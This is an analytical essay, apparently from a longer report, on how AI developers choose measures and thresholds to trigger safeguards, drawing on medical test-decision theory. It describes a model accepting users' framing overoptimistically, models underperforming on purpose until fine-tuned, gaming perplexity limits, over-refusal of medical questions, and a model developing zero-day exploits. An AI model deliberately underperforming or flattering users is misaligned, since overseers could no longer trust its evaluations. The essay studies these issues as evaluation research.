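Anthropic calls its automated tests "necessary but not sufficient" for judging biological risk. Someone designing a new biological agent would need to predict what a changed sequence does, so a model that can't do this is unlikely to replace a leading specialist. Replacing one also requires choosing a promising goal, planning months of work, noticing when the plan is failing and inventing something when the literature offers nothing. The automated tests are short and have definite answers, and Anthropic designed them to bring out particular abilities. They may miss problems that arise in real laboratories and the benefit of general improvements that make research more productive.

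The decision therefore depended on experts who worked with the model in red-team exercises. They rated its help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning that the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemists rated it about level with a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. No expert has yet given any model a 4. The chemists' disagreement suggests that human raters apply different criteria too, and a panel this small can't average out those differences.

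Anthropic identified four disqualifying weaknesses:

- The model rarely produced ideas that reviewers thought were new, and tended to return to the same design however they prompted it.
- It accepted the user's framing, gave overoptimistic plans and overlooked how errors build up over many steps.
- It occasionally misrepresented the findings of papers, though it almost never invented citations.
- It gave estimates with unjustified confidence and planned work that ignored limits on space and staff.

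The lack of new ideas is a failure of generation, but the optimism is harder to classify. Reviewers found that the model reassured them about practical obstacles until they challenged it, and then readily revised the plan. This could be response bias, where the model can tell a weak plan from a sound one but accepts both too easily, or agreeableness, where it gives up sound plans just as readily as weak ones. Testers could distinguish the two by challenging good and bad plans equally often and comparing how often the model revises each kind. If it is only response bias, a user could correct it by challenging every plan. Anthropic found that better prompting and software reduced some of the weaknesses, but gaps in ideas and knowledge remained.

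In one exercise, however, non-specialists did nearly as well as specialists. Five teams, each pairing a biologist with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against a hypothetical engineered crop disease. Two of the biologists specialised in plant disease. Their teams scored slightly higher, but graders couldn't reliably tell their plans from the others, and the best non-specialist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic agrees that the non-specialists largely overcame their lack of expertise in this case. That comes close to the definition of CB-2, which concerns replacing scarce experts. But five teams working on one defensive problem provide only weak evidence, and the specialists still caught technical details that the model missed.

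Anthropic had already described its CB-2 judgement for the previous model, Mythos 5, as "much less clear" than before, and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic restricted access to some biological abilities in both models without declaring that either had crossed the threshold.

### Working exploits in cybersecurity

In cybersecurity, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level. A model meets the definition if it can find and develop working zero-day exploits, attacks that use previously unknown flaws, in many well-protected real systems without human intervention. It also meets the definition if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a high-level goal. Both criteria describe something the model produces, and a tester can check an exploit by running it.

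OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and of a kernel, the program at the core of an operating system. They supervised for safety but offered no ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a browser build that turned out to lack some of the usual protections. It adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. Its attack on the operating system took less than 12 hours.

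These results are much easier to interpret than a prediction score of 0.40. A verified exploit proves that the model can produce one, whatever its success rate, without a human baseline or a survey. Failures remain ambiguous. In testing by Irregular, an outside security company, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on one set, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but made no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI might have reached a different conclusion if it had relied on that testing alone. Two targets are also fewer than the "many" in OpenAI's definition, so the decision still required judgement.

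The automated cyber tests also score generation, but they differ in strictness. ExploitBench combines progress over five attempts and gives partial credit for intermediate steps. Astra scored 100%, though OpenAI suspects that familiarity with old vulnerabilities inflated the result. In one task, the model couldn't exploit the flaw it was given and succeeded by recalling another. ExploitGym gives no partial credit and doesn't count success through an unintended flaw. On a new internal set of 22 targets, nearly all with flaws that had not been public, Astra succeeded on ten and Sol on one.

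Testers can run a model's software exploit to see whether it works, but they can't safely build a dangerous biological agent to test a model's design. Instead, they measure related skills and use the results to infer whether the model could design such an agent.

### Perplexity as a limit on development

Developers also need a way to judge how well a model can do AI research, since a model that speeds up AI development could help models reach every other threshold sooner. Anthropic has largely stopped relying on automated tests of this ability, because recent models exceeded the highest human scores on many of them. It asks whether a model could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also asks whether AI has dramatically accelerated progress, and looks for a sustained doubling of the pace as the sign. It found neither with Mythos 5.1. It also tracks a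 general capability index that combines many benchmarks, on which Mythos 5.1 scores about 162.

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers should compare models by how well they predict text, a measure that requires no task, and published OpenAI's own figures. Under this proposal, developers would agree on limits and promise not to cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specified milestone. Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for agreed limits on AI ability, with safeguards in place before each increase (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

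Perplexity comes directly from the token probabilities. For a text of N tokens,

loss = −(1/N) × [ln P(t₁) + ln P(t₂ | t₁) + … + ln P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)], with n = N

perplexity = e^loss

If a model gives the actual tokens of a three-token text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the loss is 1.39 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. OpenAI's evolution task uses the same kind of loss, with mutations in place of tokens.

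Perplexity differs from both AUC and a generation score because it counts only the probability of what came next and ignores how the model ranked the alternatives. Suppose two models face a question with options A to D, and the right answer is B:

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of A, B, C, D | 0.50, 0.40, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.25, 0.30, 0.25, 0.20 |
| Perplexity on the right answer | 2.5 | 3.3 |
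| Correct when sampling | 40% | 30% |
| Correct at temperature zero | No | Yes |
| Wrong options ranked below the right one | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Model X has the better perplexity and is right more often when sampling, but Model Y ranks the options better.

The measure has two advantages as a limit. Refusals can't affect it, because developers calculate it on the raw model, which has learned from text but has not yet had reinforcement learning (training by reward) or most of its safety training. It also has no maximum score for models to reach, unlike a multiple-choice test.

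The main objection to a limit on loss is that loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. Kaplan (2026) made this objection for Anthropic on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which called loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit, and included Anthropic's own loss curve. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) highlights OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on the capability index. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想*, from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 (2026), reports another of Kaplan's examples. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

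Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity still improved about half as fast as the best open-weight models overall (95% interval 35% to 75%). If so, such a limit would at most halve the speed of progress. The effect could well be smaller, because developers would move effort into reinforcement learning. Kaplan expects that shift and considers it risky, because flawed reinforcement learning environments contributed to some recent incidents of AI misbehaviour.

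A developer could also make its model's perplexity look worse on purpose. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a model can be very capable without being able to use the letter Z. If such a gap affected one token in 100 and added 10 to the loss on each, the average loss would rise by 0.1 and the perplexity by about 11%, with little effect on useful ability. The developer, rather than the model, would be causing the underperformance deliberately. Larsen, Lifland and Westover still think a perplexity limit would do some good as part of a wider scheme.

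Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. An outside tester could test every company's model on the same text and divide the loss by the number of characters, but would have to keep the text secret so that no one trained on it.

Kaplan wants developers to track three things besides loss: overall ability after all training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Neither these measures nor perplexity would replace tests for particular hazards. If hazardous biology made up one in 10,000 tokens of the test text, a model could become ten times better at predicting those tokens and its perplexity would fall by only about 0.02%. Similarly, filtering biology texts out of the training data, as O'Brien and colleagues did,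 could remove much of a model's hazardous knowledge but barely change its overall perplexity.

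## How medicine decides when a test result calls for action

Doctors often have to decide on treatment without knowing for certain whether a patient is ill. Since the 1970s, medical researchers have worked out how likely a disease must be to justify treating it, which tests are worth doing, and where a test's cut-off should be. The answers depend on both how well the test discriminates and how much harm each kind of mistake does. AUC does not measure that harm, and statisticians still argue about its use in medicine.

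### The treatment threshold

Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, two American doctors, published the basic rule in 1975. Suppose a patient has a disease with probability p and no further tests are available. Let B be the benefit of treating a sick patient, and C the harm of treating a healthy one, each compared with leaving that patient untreated. Withholding treatment is a mistake if the patient is sick, so its expected cost is pB. Treating is a mistake if the patient is healthy, so its expected cost is (1 − p)C. Treatment is the better choice when

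pB > (1 − p)C, which means p > C/(C + B)

The treatment threshold is C/(C + B). It is 50% if failing to treat a sick patient is as bad as treating a healthy one, and 10% if it is nine times as bad.

In *Clinical decision theory*, Habbema (1995) considers a patient who may have a blood clot in a deep vein. He estimates that a clot kills 10% of untreated patients and 2% of those who take blood thinners, and that the drugs cause fatal bleeding in 1% of people without a clot. The benefit B is therefore 8 percentage points and the harm C is 1, which puts the threshold for treatment at 1/9, or 11.1%. If the doctor knows only that the benefit is between five and 15 times the harm, the threshold lies between about 6% and 17%. A patient with a 40% chance of a clot is above that whole range, so the doctor can decide to treat without a more precise estimate.

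A common mistake is to use the gross value of a treatment as B. *Dichotomous tests* (2018), a textbook chapter from the University of California, San Francisco, gives the example of a $60 drug that shortens flu by a day, which the patient values at $160. Treating a patient with flu gains $100 after paying for the drug, and treating anyone else wastes $60, so the threshold is 60/(60 + 100), or 37.5%. Using $160 as B would wrongly lower the threshold to 60/(60 + 160), or 27%.

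### How a result changes the probability

A test result moves the probability of disease up or down, and the likelihood ratio measures how far. It is the chance of getting that result in a sick person divided by the chance of getting it in a healthy one. For a positive result this is H/FA, and for a negative result it is (1 − H)/(1 − FA). (Medical papers call the hit rate sensitivity, and 1 minus the false-alarm rate specificity.)

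The calculation uses odds, p/(1 − p), instead of probabilities. Among people who test positive, the sick make up a share of the whole population equal to pH and the healthy a share equal to (1 − p)FA. Dividing one by the other gives

odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

UCSF assumes that a bedside flu test has a hit rate of 75% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, so its likelihood ratios are 15 for a positive result and 0.26 for a negative one. A patient with a 10% chance of flu has odds of 1/9. A positive result raises the odds to 15/9, a probability of 62.5%, and the doctor should prescribe the drug. A negative result lowers the probability to about 3%.

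When a disease is rare, a person who tests positive may still be unlikely to have it. UCSF gives the example of a 45-year-old woman having her first mammogram. Her chance of having invasive breast cancer is 0.28%, and the test has a hit rate of 75% and a false-alarm rate of 7%. Among 10,000 such women, 21 with cancer and 698 without it would test positive. A woman who tests positive therefore has only a 2.9% chance of having cancer, which justifies further tests but not surgery.

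Doctors can make the opposite mistake with negative results. A urine test for infection in babies misses about 20% of infections, and some doctors conclude that a baby who tests negative has a 20% chance of being infected. The real chance depends on the baby's risk before the test. If the test gives false alarms in 15% of uninfected babies, a boy who tests negative has about a 14% chance of infection if his risk was 40%, and about a 0.5% chance if it was 2%.

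Likelihood ratios also depend on the patients in the study that measured them. National Academies Press' *The Use of Diagnostic Tests* lists 13 studies of how well CT scans detect the spread of lung cancer within the chest, with hit rates from 29% to 95% and false-alarm rates from 2% to 54%. Early studies of a test often compare very ill patients with healthy volunteers, who are much easier to tell apart than the patients a doctor is unsure about. A doctor who applies figures from such studies to uncertain cases will put too much trust in the result.

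### When a test cannot change the decision

A doctor who can order a test has three choices: withhold treatment, test first, or treat at once. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, gave a threshold for each boundary between them. Let T be the cost of the test, including any risk to the patient. If the doctor treats only those who test positive, the expected cost of testing is

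p(1 − H)B + (1 − p)FA × C + T

Setting this equal to the cost of withholding treatment, pB, gives the testing threshold. Setting it equal to the cost of treating, (1 − p)C, gives the test-treatment threshold:

testing threshold = (FA × C + T) / (H × B + FA × C)

test-treatment threshold = [(1 − FA)C − T] / [(1 − H)B + (1 − FA)C]

For the flu example, the thresholds are:

| Flu test | Withhold treatment below | Treat without testing above |
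|---|---|---|
| Imperfect, free | 4% | 70% |
| Perfect, costs $10 | 10% | 83% |
| Imperfect, costs $10 | 17% | 57% |

If the test is free, a patient whose chance of flu is below 4% will still be below the treatment threshold of 37.5% after a positive result, and a patient above 70% will still be above it after a negative one. In either case, the result can't change what the doctor should do. Charging for the test narrows the range of chances for which it is worth using. At about $26, the two ends of that range meet at 37.5%, and at any higher price the doctor should never use this test.

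The risk of a test narrows the range in the same way. Habbema assumes that venography, an X-ray of the veins with injected dye, shows for certain whether a patient has a clot but kills 0.2% of patients. Venography is then worth doing only if the chance of a clot is between 2.5% and 80%.

An exercise test for heart disease is often pointless for men with typical angina (chest pain that exertion brings on). About 90% of these men have coronary artery disease. An abnormal result raises the probability to 98%, and a normal one lowers it to 76%. According to National Academies Press, most doctors would start drug treatment at well below 76%, so neither result should affect that decision. The test could change the decision for a patient whose probability was close to the treatment threshold.

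UCSF suggests finding out why a test isn't worth doing by asking whether the doctor would order it if it were perfectly accurate, and then whether the doctor would order it if it were free and harmless. Doctors don't perform spinal taps on babies who have a fever but look well, because even a perfectly accurate result would rarely justify the pain and risk. They don't screen 30-year-olds with mammograms partly because false alarms would far outnumber the cancers found, even if the test were free.

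### Why doctors set higher thresholds than the formula

Doctors' own thresholds can be far above the calculated ones. de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, reviewed five studies of when clinicians would treat suspected tuberculosis. In Rwanda, 28 health workers said on average that they would want a 52.5% probability of tuberculosis before treating. When researchers put the same workers' estimates of the harms into the formula, the threshold was 2.8%. In a study of 242 health workers in India, Pakistan and Bangladesh, the corresponding figures were 25% and 2.9%.

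Published estimates of the harms gave thresholds of 2.7% and 5.9%, so the workers were roughly right about the risks. The gap arose when they combined the risks into a single judgement. One explanation is that clinicians feel worse about a death from unnecessary treatment than about a death from untreated disease. De Rooij and colleagues report that including cost and regret raised the calculated threshold in Rwanda to 11.9%. A doctor may reasonably regret one kind of death more than the other, but this preference would have to be extreme to account for the whole gap, because moving the threshold from 2.8% to 52.5% means counting the harm of treatment about 38 times as heavily.

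In other cases the formula is at fault, or at least the way people apply it. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, point out that doctors sometimes define a disease by the event that treatment should prevent, such as a second blood clot. The formula then counts that event twice, once in the probability of disease and again in the benefit of treatment. They propose a threshold for the risk of the event itself, equal to the harm of treatment divided by the share of events it prevents. If treatment seriously harmed 2% of patients and prevented 80% of clots, and the harm was as bad as a clot, treatment would be worthwhile when the risk of a clot exceeded 2.5%.

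The most practical objection is that nobody can put an exact figure on C and B. Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024), in *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, reduce this problem by rearranging the rule. Given a probability p, treatment makes sense only if failing to treat a sick patient is at least (1 − p)/p times as bad as treating a healthy one. Doctors then only have to judge whether the ratio of the two harms is above or below that threshold, which is much easier than estimating the ratio itself. For example, a healthy woman with bacteria in her urine and no symptoms has about a 6% chance of developing a symptomatic infection, so antibiotics would be justified only if undertreatment were at least about 16 times as bad as overtreatment. Nixon and colleagues judge that it isn't, and recommend waiting.

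### The best cut-off on an ROC curve

McNeil, Keeler and Adelstein (1975) showed doctors how to choose a cut-off for tests that return a number, based on harm to health, financial cost or the information a test provides. Choosing by harm or financial cost again means weighing B against C.

Suppose a laboratory lowers its cut-off slightly, which raises the hit rate by ΔH and the false-alarm rate by ΔFA. With prevalence p, the average gain per person is p × ΔH × B and the average loss is (1 − p) × ΔFA × C. Lowering the cut-off is worthwhile as long as the gain is larger, so the laboratory should stop where the slope of the ROC curve, ΔH/ΔFA, falls to

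slope = [(1 − p)/p] × (C/B)

This is the treatment threshold in another form. The slope of the curve at a cut-off is the likelihood ratio of a result exactly at that cut-off. Multiplying it by the odds of disease, p/(1 − p), gives odds of C/B, or a probability of C/(C + B).

A popular shortcut is to choose the cut-off with the highest Youden's index, H − FA. On a smooth curve, the slope at that cut-off is 1, regardless of the prevalence or how harmful each kind of error is. The index gives a percentage point of hit rate the same weight as a percentage point of false-alarm rate. If 1% of people have the disease, there are 99 healthy people for each sick one, so using the index amounts to weighting one miss the same as 99 false alarms.

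The table shows what effect this can have. It assumes that 10,000 people take a test with a d′ of 1.68, that the scores of sick and healthy people are normally distributed with equal spread, and that treatment helps a sick person eight times as much as it harms a healthy one. The net result is eight times the number of sick people treated, minus the number of healthy people treated.

| Prevalence | Cut-off | Sick people treated | Healthy people treated | Net result |
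|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Youden's index | 80 of 100 | 1,980 of 9,900 | −1,340 |
| 1% | Best slope | 26 of 100 | 96 of 9,900 | +112 |
| 50% | Youden's index | 4,000 of 5,000 | 1,000 of 5,000 | +31,000 |
| 50% | Best slope | 4,906 of 5,000 | 3,273 of 5,000 | +35,975 |

At a prevalence of 1%, Youden's cut-off does more harm than treating nobody. At 50%, it is too strict, and treating everyone without a test would do better, at +35,000. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) reject the method for this reason in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, noting that it is right only when the treatment threshold equals the prevalence.

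### Net benefit

The same weighing of hits against false alarms can also compare whole tests. If doctors treat everyone who tests positive, the total gain is TP × B − FP × C, where TP is the number of sick people treated and FP the number of healthy people treated. Dividing by B and by the number of patients, n, expresses the gain in sick people treated per patient. The ratio C/B is the odds of the treatment threshold, t/(1 − t), which gives

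net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

Vickers and Elkin (2006) proposed net benefit in *Decision curve analysis* because earlier methods often needed information that researchers didn't have. Calculating net benefit requires only the test data and a threshold. Since doctors and patients may disagree about the threshold, researchers calculate net benefit over a reasonable range of thresholds and plot the results as a decision curve. They compare the test with treating everyone and with treating no one, which has a net benefit of 0.

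Two hypothetical tests each sort the same 1,000 patients, 100 of whom are sick, into a high-risk group and a low-risk group.

| | Test 1 | Test 2 |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk group | 90 sick, 270 healthy | 50 sick, 20 healthy |
| Risk in the high-risk group | 25% | 71% |
| Low-risk group | 10 sick, 630 healthy | 50 sick, 880 healthy |
| Risk in the low-risk group | 1.6% | 5.4% |
| AUC | 0.80 | 0.74 |
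| Net benefit at a threshold of 20% | 0.0225 | 0.045 |

Test 1 has the higher AUC but only half the net benefit at a threshold of 20%. It finds 40 more sick patients but also leads doctors to treat 250 more healthy ones. At that threshold, treating one sick patient is worth four unnecessary treatments, so finding 40 more justifies only 160. At a threshold of 5%, it would justify 760, and Test 1 would be the better choice, with a net benefit of 0.076. Test 2 would be useless at 5%, because even the patients it classes as low-risk have a risk above that, so doctors would treat everyone.

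Net benefit also depends on the prevalence in the sample. If researchers recruited 500 sick and 500 healthy people, as they often do to save money, Test 1 would have the higher net benefit even at a threshold of 20% (0.41 versus 0.25). They would need to reweight the results to match the prevalence in ordinary practice. AUC would be the same in both samples, which is one of its advantages.

Van Calster and colleagues apply net benefit to ADNEX, a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant and can help surgeons choose between advanced and conservative surgery. Among 894 patients, it had an AUC of 0.91. At the usual threshold of 10%, it flagged 414 of the 434 malignant tumours and 164 of the 460 benign ones, for a net benefit of 0.44. Advanced surgery for everyone would have had a net benefit of 0.43. Compared with that, using the model would have spared 296 women unnecessary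 advanced surgery but missed 20 cancers. At this threshold, each cancer counts as much as nine unnecessary operations, so the gain was equivalent to finding about 13 more cancers. This is useful, but much smaller than one might expect from the AUC.

### The dispute over AUC

John Swets, a co-author of the 1966 book on signal detection theory, recommended AUC for medical tests in a 1988 article in *Science* because it measures discrimination independently of the criterion. In 2009 the statistician David Hand argued that AUC only appears neutral, because it includes hidden assumptions about how much each kind of error matters. He calculated the average loss, over many treatment thresholds, for someone who uses the best cut-off for each one. Hand showed that ranking tests by AUC is equivalent to ranking them by this kind of average, but with a different mix of thresholds for each test. The mix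 matches the distribution of risks that the test assigns to patients, assuming those risks are accurate.

In the hypothetical example, Test 1 puts 36% of patients at a risk of 25% and the other 64% at 1.6%. Its AUC therefore corresponds to an average loss that gives 36% of the weight to a treatment threshold of 25% and 64% to a threshold of 1.6%. For Test 2, the weights are 7% on a threshold of 71% and 93% on a threshold of 5.4%. The harm of treating a healthy patient depends on the treatment, not on which test the doctor used, so it makes no sense to judge the two tests by different thresholds.

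Hand's alternative, the H measure, uses the same mix of cost ratios for every test. The researcher can choose the mix, but *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (Hand and Anagnostopoulos, 2012) suggests a default for data in which one group is much larger than the other. This default gives the most weight to the case where the treatment threshold equals the prevalence, which Youden's index also assumes. A researcher who knows something about the real costs should therefore replace the default.

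Peter Flach and colleagues replied in 2011 that AUC does have a coherent interpretation. Hand's result depends on the user always choosing the best cut-off for the costs. If the user instead picks a cut-off at random from the patients' scores, the expected loss falls linearly as AUC rises, and the mix of costs is the same for every test. This answers the charge of incoherence, but it doesn't make AUC a good guide to treatment, because a sensible doctor wouldn't choose a cut-off at random. Hand's criticism also doesn't affect AUC's original meaning, which is the share of correctly ranked pairs.

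Researchers in radiology also dispute whether the scores themselves are any good. Halligan, Altman and Mallett (2015), in *Disadvantages of using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve*, drew on a study of CT colonography, a scan of the bowel for growths called polyps. Radiologists gave confidence scores, which researchers used to draw ROC curves. The scores fell into two clusters, far from a normal distribution. As a result, much of the area under the curve (AUC) lay beneath parts of the fitted curve with no patient data. They also object that AUC leaves out prevalence and the consequences of errors, and recommend net benefit instead.

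*Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* (Mallett, Halligan and colleagues, 2014) used data from ten radiologists who read 107 cases. It examined five of them in detail and found that AUC could give a different result from the radiologists' own reports of whether polyps were present. This is a strong argument against asking radiologists for confidence scores they don't use in practice. The argument is weaker for a program that gives every patient a finely graded score, because AUC then needs no fitted curve.

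Van Calster and colleagues reviewed 32 measures for medical prediction models and found "no grounds to call AUROC misleading" (AUROC is another abbreviation for AUC). They argue that AUC measures discrimination, and that critics who fault it for ignoring the harm from errors want a measure of something else. But they also hold that no AUC, however high, shows that a model is useful.

A model needs calibrated risks as well as discrimination. For example, dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the AUC at 0.91, but no patient would reach the 10% threshold for advanced surgery. Van Calster and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the AUC, a calibration plot, a measure such as net benefit with a decision curve, and a plot of the predicted risks of sick and healthy patients.

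They advise against using overall accuracy at any threshold other than 50%, and against using partial AUC. Partial AUC can be used to ignore cut-offs with a hit rate below 90%, for instance, but whether 90% is an acceptable minimum depends on the prevalence and on how many false alarms come with it. That is a good objection if the limit is meant to reflect the relative harms of misses and false alarms. Partial AUC can still describe the relevant part of a curve when something else, such as a fixed number of hospital appointments, limits how many false alarms are possible.

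*Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* (2026) trains risk scores to maximize net benefit, instead of using the measure only to judge a finished model.

### A real gain in discrimination: the Swedish mammography trial

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial comparing this method with AI-supported reading. The trial included 105,934 women, split equally between the two methods, according to HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026).

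The hit rate was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without it, a difference that epocrates, a medical reference service, reports as statistically significant. The ASCO Post's *Interval cancer rate with AI-supported mammography screening* reports a specificity of 98.5% in both groups, which means a false-alarm rate of 1.5%.

Radiologists could have raised the hit rate by calling back more women for further tests, but this would also have caused more false alarms. Assuming normal distributions with equal spreads, the standard readings had a d′ of about 2.8. Moving the criterion alone to reach a hit rate of 80.5% would have raised the false-alarm rate to about 2.6%, or 11 more false alarms per 1,000 healthy women. Unequal spreads would change that estimate, but the 95% interval for the false-alarm rate was only 1.4% to 1.6%. AI support therefore seems to have improved discrimination.

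The trial could count only diagnosed cancers, which were those found at screening and the interval cancers, diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Combined with the hit rates, these figures imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it.

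Known cancers therefore totaled 8.0 per 1,000 in the AI-supported group and 6.7 in the other, though random assignment should have made the real numbers similar. AI-supported screening evidently found cancers that would otherwise have stayed hidden for at least two years. Some of them would have become dangerous later, and others might never have caused harm. The AI-supported group also had fewer interval cancers that were invasive, large or of the more aggressive types, which is encouraging because preventing those is a main purpose of screening.

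AI-supported reading finds more cancers with the same false-alarm rate, so it has the higher net benefit at every treatment threshold. Doctors who disagree about how harmful a false alarm is can therefore agree that AI-supported reading is better, as long as the extra cancers are worth finding.

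## Which measure should trigger safeguards

AI developers can also use medicine's rule, with B as the harm that safeguards prevent when a model is dangerous and C as the loss from restricting a harmless one. But they must first decide whether to test discrimination or generation. They may restrict a model that has never written anything dangerous if they rely on discrimination, or release a model with far more knowledge than its output has shown so far if they rely on generation.

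### The case for discrimination

The argument for discrimination has three premises:

- Safeguards should match what a determined user could get out of a model.
- Such a user can cheaply change how often the model refuses and which answers it tends to produce.
- These changes leave the model's discrimination about the same.

If all three are true, a discrimination score predicts what a determined user could do with the model better than the model's current output does.

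How a developer releases a model affects what users can get out of it. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, explains how a red team can stand in for dangerous users. A team of 100 full-time contractors probably outnumbers the lone terrorists who might misuse a hosted model, and its members are probably more skilled. If prompting methods improve, the developer can repeat the test and tighten the safeguards. But a developer who publishes a model's weights can't take them back, and no red team can represent everyone who will work on the model in later years. The case for using discrimination to trigger safeguards is therefore strongest for open-weight models.

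Refusals take little training to remove. Fine-tuning on a single example restored the full scores of Taylor and colleagues' underperforming models. It is harder to judge a model that rarely produces the right answer, because the cause could be either a poor prompt or a missing ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) notes that if a model fails 128 times out of 128, its true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%. At that rate, a user who can recognise success has a 99% chance of getting it within 200 attempts, but the true rate could also be practically zero. A high discrimination score makes it more likely that the model has the ability but doesn't prove it, since the model trained on Hamiltonian cycles recognised correct routes without ever writing one.

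Whether discrimination stays the same depends on the scoring function. AUC barely moved when Dong and colleagues shifted their models' criterion. In Laubrock's study, post-training changed how well the models' answers discriminated, but the probes' discrimination hardly changed on one of the two tasks. Probes may therefore be the more stable measure. The weakest point in the argument is that they are also the least direct evidence of what a model can do, because some of their success may come from the labels used to train them.

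Supporters of discrimination scores can reply that a first test mainly has to avoid missing a dangerous capability. Labels, clues in the answer options and lucky guesses raise a discrimination score, so they cause false alarms, which a developer can investigate. Refusals and poor prompts lower a generation score, so the developer may miss a capability and never find out.

### The case for generation

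A model that judges a user's plan also produces an output, and its criticism may be exactly what the user needs. The argument that harm requires an output is therefore not a reason to prefer generation as the measure. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes help with writing a plan from help with improving one. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) In this study for Amazon, people with little relevant education planned hypothetical attacks. One group used a model from the start, another had only the internet, and a third began with the internet and revised its plans with the model a day later. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them.

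Plans written with the model sometimes earned ratings equal to expert instruction, but the study confirmed a material benefit in only one of the four domains, radiological. In the other three, expert-sounding text made the model seem more useful than the study could confirm. Generation scores could mislead in the same way, since a grader who saw only the text might have flagged a danger in all four.

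Long tasks provide a stronger argument. If a model gets each step of a 40-step task right 95% of the time and any error ruins the result, it will succeed 13% of the time. At 99% per step, it will succeed 67% of the time. If the 95% model also catches and repairs half its errors, its success rate rises to 36%. Catching an error is a form of discrimination, but repairing it and deciding what to do next are other skills, which a test with ready-made answers doesn't measure.

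Models that score well on tests do not necessarily help more novices finish laboratory work. The trial of 153 novices in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) used models that did well on the VCT and similar tests. After eight weeks, four of the 77 participants with AI had completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet. The AI group got further at 21 of the 22 tracked steps, so the models seemed to help. But the models often gave wrong answers on the cloning task, and participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

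Novices benefited more on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The exception was a virology test with long written answers, on which they scored 0.534 with AI and 0.582 without it. Output length can't be the whole explanation, because the average score on one coding task rose from 0.167 to 0.778. A plausible difference is that novices can test a program by running it but can't check a virology protocol that way.

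False alarms also cause problems. Fable 5 refused 17% of medical licensing questions, which gives some idea of how strict biology safeguards could affect ordinary users. If every capable new model tests positive, the test no longer helps the developer decide anything. The VCT is already close to that point for leading models.

Supporters of generation can also answer the objection that a low score may not last by improving the elicitation instead of changing the measure. They can remove refusals, fine-tune the model on an example and allow many attempts. With repeated attempts, the score depends on how the results are combined. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) reports a ceiling, the share of tasks a model solves at least once, and a floor, the share it solves every time. If a model has four attempts at each of ten tasks, and solves nine tasks at least once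 but none every time, its ceiling is 90% and its floor is 0%. The ceiling is the better figure to compare with a cut-off if users can recognise success, as with a software exploit. If they can't, the average is closer to what they would get.

The right measure also depends on the threat. Gekker and colleagues recommend scoring success on the complete task when the concern is a model acting alone, and success on separate steps when the concern is a model helping a person. A model that gets 90% of a procedure right and fails at the end scores zero on the complete task, but a skilled user might be able to supply the missing step.

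### What it means to have a capability

Part of the disagreement is about what it means to be able to do something. Linguists distinguish competence, the underlying ability, from performance, what someone does on a given occasion. Someone who can tell Ming vases from forgeries still has that ability in a dark room, though they would do badly on a test there.

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) apply this distinction to AI. In their account, a model can do X if, under some conditions, such as a particular prompt and sampling method, it reliably succeeds at X whenever it "tries". An output counts as an attempt at X if aiming at X is the best explanation for it, even if the model has no intentions.

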